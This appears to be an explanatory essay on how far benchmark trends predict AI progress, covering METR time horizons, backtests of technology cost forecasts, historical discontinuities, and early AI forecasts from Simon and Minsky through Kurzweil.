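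This may be why OpenAI's researchers value their agents so highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers also complained about "AI slop" that needs close review. Given the results of METR's trial, neither opinion is good evidence of time saved, although such a lopsided preference is hard to explain by misjudgement alone.

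### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, using data that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model for the Google figure. Benchmark trends imply horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. By his comparison, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid automation by the AI Futures Project, is more than 100 times too high.

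Naam estimates the benchmark side of his comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into task lengths, counting every five points as a doubling. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio probably understates the gap because it uses an older model, but it avoids extrapolating beyond METR's measurements.

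A larger problem is that METR's and OpenAI's time estimates may be based on people with different levels of expertise. METR's task lengths reflect skilled programmers who are new to the material, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's September report gives only the time "a human" would take. If that human already knows the project, a task that METR would list at 160 minutes might count as 16. Nobody timed people on OpenAI's tasks, so the two scales can't be converted with confidence. Naam replies that his gaps exceed a factor of ten, which is true, but a tenfold correction would shrink them to factors of about three and four.

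His figure for OpenAI is also higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's tools sometimes break, so Naam raises the success rate to allow for both. OpenAI's two October rates offer a rough check. The middles of the two time bands are one doubling apart, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In METR's logistic curve, the slope $\beta$ is then the difference between the logarithms of the odds of success:

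$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46.$$

This is within the range METR finds on its own tasks. Without any adjustment, the curve puts the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon at 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, because 16 minutes lies far outside the two bands, but it suggests his number is the right order of magnitude. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks is about 18 times the curve's 2.2 hours.

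### Is the gap growing?

If real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor, the trend still carries over, with a delay. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If differences in expertise account for a factor of ten, the remaining delay is about seven months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. (Google's data cover one period, so they can't show growth at all.)

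Repeating the calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. It therefore doubled about every five months up to October, close to METR's pace. For the 80% horizon, the answer depends heavily on how many requests were impossible in the first place. If a share $u$ of them were, the agents' success rate on the remaining tasks is the published rate divided by $1-u$. Assuming the same share in both months gives the following:

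| Share of impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

Even in the last row, the October horizon is a twelfth of the nine hours that benchmarks imply, so Naam is right that a large gap in level remains after the adjustment. His claim about growth is much less secure because it depends on how many requests were impossible. If none were, agents at OpenAI were hardly becoming more reliable on short tasks, but if a fifth were, their 80% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's trend.

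Naam worked from OpenAI's monthly figures, which are better evidence than two bands and a fitted curve, and he says the uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. But June to October is only four months, long enough for just one doubling on METR's trend, and a change in what researchers delegated could hide a doubling or look like one. The success rates can also be compared without fitting a curve. In October, agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March at tasks half as long (23%). At that modest level of success, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, unless the mix of tasks explains the difference.

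There is no settled reply to Naam's comparison. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and people disagree about how to interpret this, according to MIT Technology Review as relayed by Newsroom America. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected a considerable gap between benchmark times and real ones. Forecasters who allowed for a gap in advance can reasonably say that finding one doesn't refute them, but they then have to defend how large a gap they assumed.

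### Work that needs judgement

Success on tests carries over best to real work where answers can also be checked. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, in which research groups used coding agents to repair or rebuild old scientific software, mostly in biology. One group combined 15 quality-control tools for genetic data into a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from 15.5 hours to 15 minutes. Another rebuilt a program that maps short stretches of genetic sequence to their place in the genome. The researchers ran the old and new versions on 10,000 yeast sequences, and more than 99.8% of the results agreed.

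In that comparison, the old program supplied the correct answers. Across the eight cases, the agents did well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct. Much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

Models fell short on two tasks in METR's November 2026 suite, which Kinniment and colleagues presented, and neither task had an answer key. One was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. This is part of METR's own work, and it requires judging which questions are worth asking. The other was to score philosophical arguments, which tests whether models can recognise good reasoning when no program can check their scores.

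METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but models are improving at this task. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or say how far above the bar a useful design would be. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

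Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it depends on quick checks, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice. If this is the main obstacle, benchmark scores could keep rising on trend while judgement improves at a different rate.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test on whole research projects. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. The team gave the questions to AI agents, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers reviewed the papers the agents wrote. Because the original work was unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online.

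The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and they stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the logs show specific failures of judgement that don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

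The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to also measure such work in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR calculated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates.

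Six models had up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and newer models have come out since. The contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which hardly happens in a benchmark whose tasks all have a known solution. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

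## How well has trend extrapolation worked for other technologies?

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, which is too short a record to show how long such trends usually hold. Researchers have decades of cost data for many other technologies, so they can pick a past year, extrapolate from the data that existed then, and compare the forecast with what happened. These backtests provide a base rate for AI, meaning the error to expect from a trend forecast before considering anything special about AI.

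### Sixty-two technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and beer. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years. For each past year, they fitted curves to the earlier data alone, forecast the cost in every later year, and measured how far off the forecasts were.

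Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas, of which two matter most. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A third formula, which combined the two, fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that they left it out of the final comparison. That comparison covered 37,745 forecast errors.

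Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They performed so similarly because production itself grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production is $x = Ae^{gt}$ and cost is $y = Be^{-kt}$, then eliminating time gives

$$y \propto x^{-k/g},$$

which is Wright's law. If production doubles every three years, for example, a cost that falls 10% a year also falls 27% per doubling of production, and the data can't show which of the two regularities is the cause. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

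Nagy and colleagues describe the forecast error as growing by 2.5% a year, but this figure refers to the square root of the error's base-10 logarithm. That root starts at about 0.18 and rises by 0.025 a year, so it reaches 0.43 after ten years. Squaring gives 0.185, and $10^{0.185}$ is about 1.5. A typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

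For comparison, a cost that falls 7% a year halves in about ten years, so a forecast of no change over that period would be off by a factor of two. Extrapolation is more accurate than that, but not by a huge margin. Its advantage is larger for technologies that improve quickly, unless the errors in extrapolating them grow just as much.

### How the error grows

They do grow, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. Their model treats the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

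$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. (Farmer and Lafond write $K$ for $\sigma$.) After an unusually expensive year, an ordinary regression forecasts a return to the trend line the next year, whereas in a random walk the shock persists and every later forecast starts from the new level.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds $\tau$ times the average change over the past $m$ years. The forecast can then go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds $\sigma^2\tau$ to the variance. The estimated average is also uncertain, with variance $\sigma^2/m$, and multiplying it by $\tau$ adds $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. The standard error is therefore

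$$\sigma\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

More data shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The two terms are equal when someone forecasts as many years ahead as they have years of data.

Real shocks also tend to come in runs, with a good year following a good year. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a share $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next, which changes the standard error to

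$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\left(1 + \frac{2(m-1)}{m}\theta + \theta^2\right)\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}}.$$

When $\theta = 0$, this reduces to the simple formula. The value of $\theta$ that best matched the actual errors was 0.63. Suppose a technology has a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a forecaster has six yearly changes to work from. The errors, in natural logarithms and as factors in either direction, are as follows.

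| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks ($\theta = 0.63$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54, a factor of 1.7 | 0.53, a factor of 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.06, a factor of 2.9 | 1.32, a factor of 3.7 |
| 6 | 1.73, a factor of 5.7 | 2.24, a factor of 9.4 |

These are standard errors, so about a third of outcomes would fall outside even those ranges. The table also assumes that the forecaster knows $\sigma$. Estimating it from the same six changes multiplies the error by a further $\sqrt{(m-1)/(m-3)}$, or about 1.3. (That factor is exact for independent shocks and only approximate for correlated ones when $m$ is this small.)

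Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from just six years of data. With independent shocks, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With $\theta$ at 0.63, its predictions matched the real errors well at nearly every forecast horizon. So a very simple model can predict quite accurately how wrong its own forecast is likely to be, even though it can't predict what a technology will cost. The match is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because the individual series suggest a $\theta$ of only about 0.25. The higher value may reflect something else, such as changes in the trend itself.

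Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though far fewer technologies had long enough records to test this. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. This is some evidence for fitting METR's trend to the whole series since 2019, although shorter fits have matched the newest AI results better.

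However, they chose the 53 technologies with hindsight. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have had the full record. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled could have looked like a good trend at the time and still have been dropped from the test. The results therefore apply to trends that turned out to be real, and people dispute whether some of the AI series are real trends.

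Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how wide a realistic range can be. They used 33 yearly changes, with costs falling about 10% a year and a $\sigma$ of 0.15, and estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same numbers imply a median 2030 price of 15 cents per watt, down from 82 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20.

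### Experts against curves

A forecaster could instead ask experts on the technology. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts' forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. That is only one case, but Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) systematically compared expert and model-based forecasts for energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*.

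One study compared forecasts for six technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from earlier expert elicitations, which are structured surveys in which experts give a range of likely values. Others were generated from Moore's law and Wright's law, using only data from before each forecast date. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' median forecasts were closer to it.

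Experts probably did worse than the models partly because they were overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models in forecasts for 2030. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fault in earlier reviews, where actual values too often fell outside the experts' ranges.

But all the methods, including the curves, underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, as policy and market forces pushed clean technologies forward. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent findings that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. So the slight optimism that Farmer and Lafond found at long range doesn't hold in general. In CMCC's *Recent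 technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers behind the comparison cautions that it covers a single period and energy technologies whose costs are correlated. Because all six benefited from the same climate policies, they count as closer to one or two independent cases than to six.

Experts may still be useful where a technology has no cost curve yet. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what it would cost in future. They then used the record of similar technologies to turn the answers into cost forecasts. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of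 actual costs.

### What a score for old predictions is worth

Cost curves cover a narrow kind of question. Most long-range predictions about technology concern events, such as when some machine will exist or how many people will use it. Several researchers, including Kott and Perconti (2018), have scored old collections of these predictions. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. He also commissioned a study by Mullins (2018) of forecasts at least ten years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

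Some forecasts are hard to check because their wording is vague. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is not. The decade in which the growth of the internet made it true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over, the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

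The more serious problem is that the share of correct forecasts means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Someone who makes 100 predictions, of which 60 are nearly certain and 40 are coin flips, will get about 80 right with no insight. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and being right half the time is poor for someone who claimed 90% confidence but fine for someone who claimed 50%. Comparing forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, would help, but the old studies seldom allow this. Mullins's study included baselines, but Muehlhauser didn't find them convincing.

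He adds that the original forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody had planned to check. The studies also can't show which methods helped, and past forecasting exercises may not resemble the forecasts anyone needs now. These objections apply equally to studies in which forecasters scored badly. Given these objections, nobody has shown that long-range technology forecasts are worthless, as is popularly claimed, or that they are useful.

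Backtests of cost curves avoid most of these problems because the forecasts are exact numbers, the method is fixed, and a no-change forecast is available for comparison. But this is possible because they are limited to quantities with long yearly records, and Muehlhauser was explicitly looking for studies with a wider range of questions.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* scores the breakthrough technologies picked by the magazine MIT Technology Review and judges that the magazine did poorly, probably because it looked for advances in science. The paper suggests monitoring components such as integrated circuits, whose rapid improvement over decades made computers and much else economically feasible.

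### Ships, pyramids and other jumps

A trend can also break too abruptly for anyone's error bars to have covered it. The AI Impacts study of discontinuities looked for such breaks in 38 trends. Grace (2020), who reports the results, calls a jump large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if she judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. A large jump may not be robust if the data are sparse or noisy, because the earlier rate is then uncertain.

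Ten events produced large, robust jumps in technological trends, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile. Five more produced robust jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and another 48 produced less clear jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Averaged over the trends' whole histories, such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade.

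That rate is hard to apply to AI. The sample is biased towards trends with jumps, so the rate is too high for technology in general. But some of the series cover thousands of years, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so it is too low for modern technologies.

The steamship SS Great Eastern of 1858 is the strangest case. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Lacking a complete record of the largest ships, Grace compared it with the Royal Navy's ships of the line and put it about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the route never had enough traffic, and the ship lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

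Extrapolating in 1857 would have badly underestimated the largest ship of 1858, the Great Eastern. Forecasts extrapolated from that ship would then have been too high for decades. The 400-year figure is based on linear or exponential growth, but naval ships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola fitted the past better, but extrapolating it gave infinitely large ships within about a decade, so a curve that fits an accelerating series well can still produce an absurd forecast.

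The Egyptian pyramids show a similar pattern over a longer period. The height of the tallest structure rose from 13 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Some sudden jumps in performance came from smooth progress. Aeroplanes steadily got faster and flew further, but they didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the average speed of the fastest crossing roughly quadrupled. Grace thinks a forecaster could have predicted the similar jump that missiles caused by watching rockets improve faster than planes. For AI, the lesson is to start tracking the abilities a job requires before AI can do the job.

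Fairly sharp changes in growth rate were more common than large jumps, occurring at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a discontinuity came with the change. Grace made this count quickly and says it needs checking. If it is right, a sudden advance is a reason to expect further fast progress, though the Great Eastern is an exception. Trends that had looked consistently exponential or consistently linear were about half as likely to contain a discontinuity as those that switched between the two.

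### How similar is AI?

The transistors, memory chips and hard disks that AI relies on are among the fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection, so a forecast that computing will keep getting cheaper has a good statistical basis. Forecasts of what AI models can do have a less direct basis, because the evidence comes from other kinds of measurement.

A rough comparison is still possible using GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the three Claude models from Anthropic's example, which came out about a year apart. The natural logarithm of the horizon rose by about 0.1, 3.1 and 2.1 in the three successive years. The last column below shows each technology's noise divided by its speed, which is the size of a typical yearly shock in months of normal progress.

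| Technology | Improvement per year (natural log) | Noise $\sigma$ | Noise in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polystyrene | 0.06 | 0.09 | 18 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 18 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 7 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 |
| AI time horizon | 1.78 | 1.51 | 10 |

AI's horizon has improved far faster than any technology in the collection, but relative to its speed, its progress has been about as erratic as that of memory chips. This fits a pattern Farmer and Lafond found across their technologies, in which those that improved faster also tended to improve more erratically, though they know of no reason to have expected this.

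When a trend is fast, a forecast can be wrong by a large factor but only a modest amount of time. With independent shocks, forecasting two years ahead from these three changes gives a standard error of about 2.8, which is a factor of 16 in task length, or about 19 months. Three changes are far too few to estimate $\sigma$ properly, and the correction for estimating it divides by $m-3$, which is zero here. Some of the noise is also measurement error, which doesn't accumulate, and METR's full series contains many more models. But an error of a year or two on a two-year forecast would be ordinary for a technology.

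AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps works less well for AI. In a series that doubles every four months, a jump equal to ten years of progress means 30 extra doublings, which would take a 40-hour time horizon to about five million years. No realistic advance would be that large. AI could transform an economy without producing such a jump, so the absence of jumps in AI series is weak evidence against revolutionary change.

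AI trends are also measured in less stable units than cost trends. Cost data have some of this problem, because a television today is much better than one from 1960, and Farmer and Lafond think that unchanging units would probably improve the forecasts. But a dollar per kilowatt-hour means roughly the same thing in any decade, whereas METR's doubling time changed when METR changed its tasks, and points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have no physical meaning. Forecasts from AI trends should therefore probably have wider error bars than the formula gives.

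Forecasts also depend on what drives the trend. If AI follows Moore's law, progress can be predicted from the passage of time alone. If it follows something like Wright's law, progress depends on how much developers invest and build, and it would slow if spending on computing power stopped growing exponentially. Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell from their cost data which law is right, because they had too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth. Even a forecaster who is sure of Wright's law has to decide whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that the same learning rate gives materially different cost forecasts depending on how far experience spreads between regions and between versions of a technology.

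## How did forecasts of AI made before 2015 turn out?

AI has a long record of failed forecasts, which sceptics often cite against new ones, but the accuracy of early forecasts varied with the method used. Forecasters who saw a program do something impressive and expected the rest of human intelligence to follow soon did badly. Those who extended a measured series, such as chess ratings or the growth of computing power, usually got the series roughly right but were much worse at predicting what it would lead to.

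### Forecasts from a few impressive programs

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Ten years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He based his argument on a wider range of programs, which played games or learned to play them, solved non-numerical mathematical problems, or handled ordinary sentences.

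Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many AI forecasts made before 2015. Several of these forecasts were by the mathematician I. J. Good, who expected a clever enough machine to design a better one, leading to explosive progress.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Hard to score, since he didn't say which critics |
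| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | False, then and now |
| Good, 1962: machines start an explosion in science | 1978 | False |
| Minsky, 1967: few kinds of intellectual work beyond machines | about 1992 to 1997 | False |
| Good, 1970: a machine far cleverer than any human | 1984 to 2004 | False |

None of the three had measured a rate of progress. Each program showed that a machine could do one kind of task, but nobody knew how quickly programs were improving or how much harder the remaining tasks were. Many early researchers thought chess would settle this, because they believed a program that mastered it would have reached the core of human intellect. Good's dates show how little evidence constrained these forecasts. Between 1962 and 1970, his best guess moved from 1978 to 1994.

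### How common was the optimism?

The most extravagant quotation from the period may well be made up. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot named Shakey was almost ready to explore the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

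Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those in rough, irregular surroundings. This makes the forecast less extreme about employment, but it doesn't make the technical claim more accurate, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines are able to do.

Other experts were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI publications gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

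He concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second boom in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow problem. Some of them worked, and by 1986 one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. The common complaint that AI experts have promised human-level machines within 20 years since the 1950s therefore applies mostly to a few famous people in the first two decades.

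### Chess ratings

Chess has one of the longest records of any AI ability. Players' results determine their Elo ratings, and a player whose rating is $D$ points higher can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 50 points gives 57%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. This is the same logistic function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with the opponent in place of the benchmark.

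Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. Progress had been smooth on the scale of years since the 1960s, except in the last five years of her data. During that time AI research went through at least two "AI winters", in which funding and enthusiasm fell, but a series this smooth leaves little room for them. A likely reason is that roughly half of the gain came from faster hardware, which kept improving whatever happened to AI budgets. Chess programs also needed few people. One man wrote Houdini, the top program of 2013, with ideas from open-source programs. (The ratings of the earliest programs are rough estimates, so they could hide a short pause.)

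The best chess programs of 1980 had ratings of around 2,000, and a world champion has about 2,800. At 50 points a year, a machine would have closed the gap in 1996. At 40 points a year, the rate L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 for the period since 1960, it would have taken until 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both rates include data from after 1980, so these estimates rely partly on hindsight, and ratings from games between computers don't match human ratings exactly. Even so, the estimates were off by at most three years, compared with 30 for Simon's forecast.

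Chess programs kept improving after they passed human level. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, according to Grace, who knows of no particular upper bound on ratings. A program with that rating still can't do anything except play chess. The trend in ratings was a good guide to when a champion would lose, but the early researchers were wrong about what else would follow.

Even this series depends on how people measured it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that in 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by four years' worth of progress. The association had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the same time, or 2.4 years of normal progress, so the faster hardware may account for more than half of the jump.

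### Were other algorithms as regular?

Chess was one of two games that Grace studied, and together they formed one of her six domains.

| Domain | Progress |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | performance up 5 to 15% a year in competitions |
| Games | chess up 50 points a year, Go up about one handicap stone a year |
| Factoring | the largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year |
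| Physics simulation | about half of the improvement came from hardware |
| Operations research | some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year |
| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

In most of these areas, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Years without any progress were rare, and chess, Go and factoring improved fairly consistently over periods of a few years. Over shorter periods, progress could be uneven. In one series of Go matches against strong young players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it didn't change for three years.

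Grace warns that her sample probably overstates how fast algorithms improve. The physics and optimisation examples had attracted attention because they improved quickly, and developers tend to improve whatever someone is measuring. In machine learning, however, the sample understated progress. AI Impacts later added a note that progress there had sped up since her data ended in 2013. Anyone who took "steeply diminishing" to mean that the field was running out of ideas would have failed to anticipate the rise of deep learning.

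She explains in her own paper why that reading was unsafe. Whether progress is slowing down or speeding up can depend on how it is measured. If developers keep doubling a chess program's speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its rating grows only linearly. In machine translation, an extra percentage point of accuracy is arguably worth much more above 90% than around 30%, so usefulness can grow faster even as gains in accuracy slow.

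### Matching the brain's computing power

Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the estimated computing power of the human brain.

Unlike Simon and Minsky, Moravec extrapolated from a real trend, and computing did keep getting cheaper. Even if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of 100, his forecast would be too early by only $2 \times \log_2 100$, or about 13 years, assuming computing power doubles every two years.

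Hardware alone isn't enough, though. Someone also has to work out how to write the program, and no formula predicts how long that will take. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine, but nobody has made one as intelligent as a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, object that arguments from computing power work only if AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often leave out this assumption.

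The objection is sound, but Moravec was more accurate than most of his contemporaries about what would drive progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that growth in training compute accounts for nearly half of the recent rise in AI capability.

### Kurzweil's report cards

Ray Kurzweil also based his forecasts on the growth of computing, but his were far more detailed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, so later readers can check many of its predictions.

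*Assessing Kurzweil* split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order. The graders couldn't decide on slightly more than 10% of them. The paper calls him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". It argues that even 30% of the statements being true would have been much better than chance, because they weren't yes-or-no questions. This is fair, but without a baseline we can't tell from the score how much his method added.

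The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. This time 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, though not all of them finished the list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Grade | Share of predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Both sets of forecasts come from the same book, so the same person made them with the same knowledge. They differ mainly in how far ahead they reach, and the longer-range forecasts were less accurate, as they are for cost curves.

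A forecast about a technology can fail even if computing power grows exactly as expected. Kurzweil, for example, wrongly expected phone calls in 2019 to routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays at the eye, that could fool people into thinking the caller was in the room. Faster chips may be necessary for that, but someone also has to design a comfortable, affordable display, and people have to want to wear it.

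### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. Armstrong and Sotala found little sign of skill in the predictions, because the dates often differed by 50 years or more.

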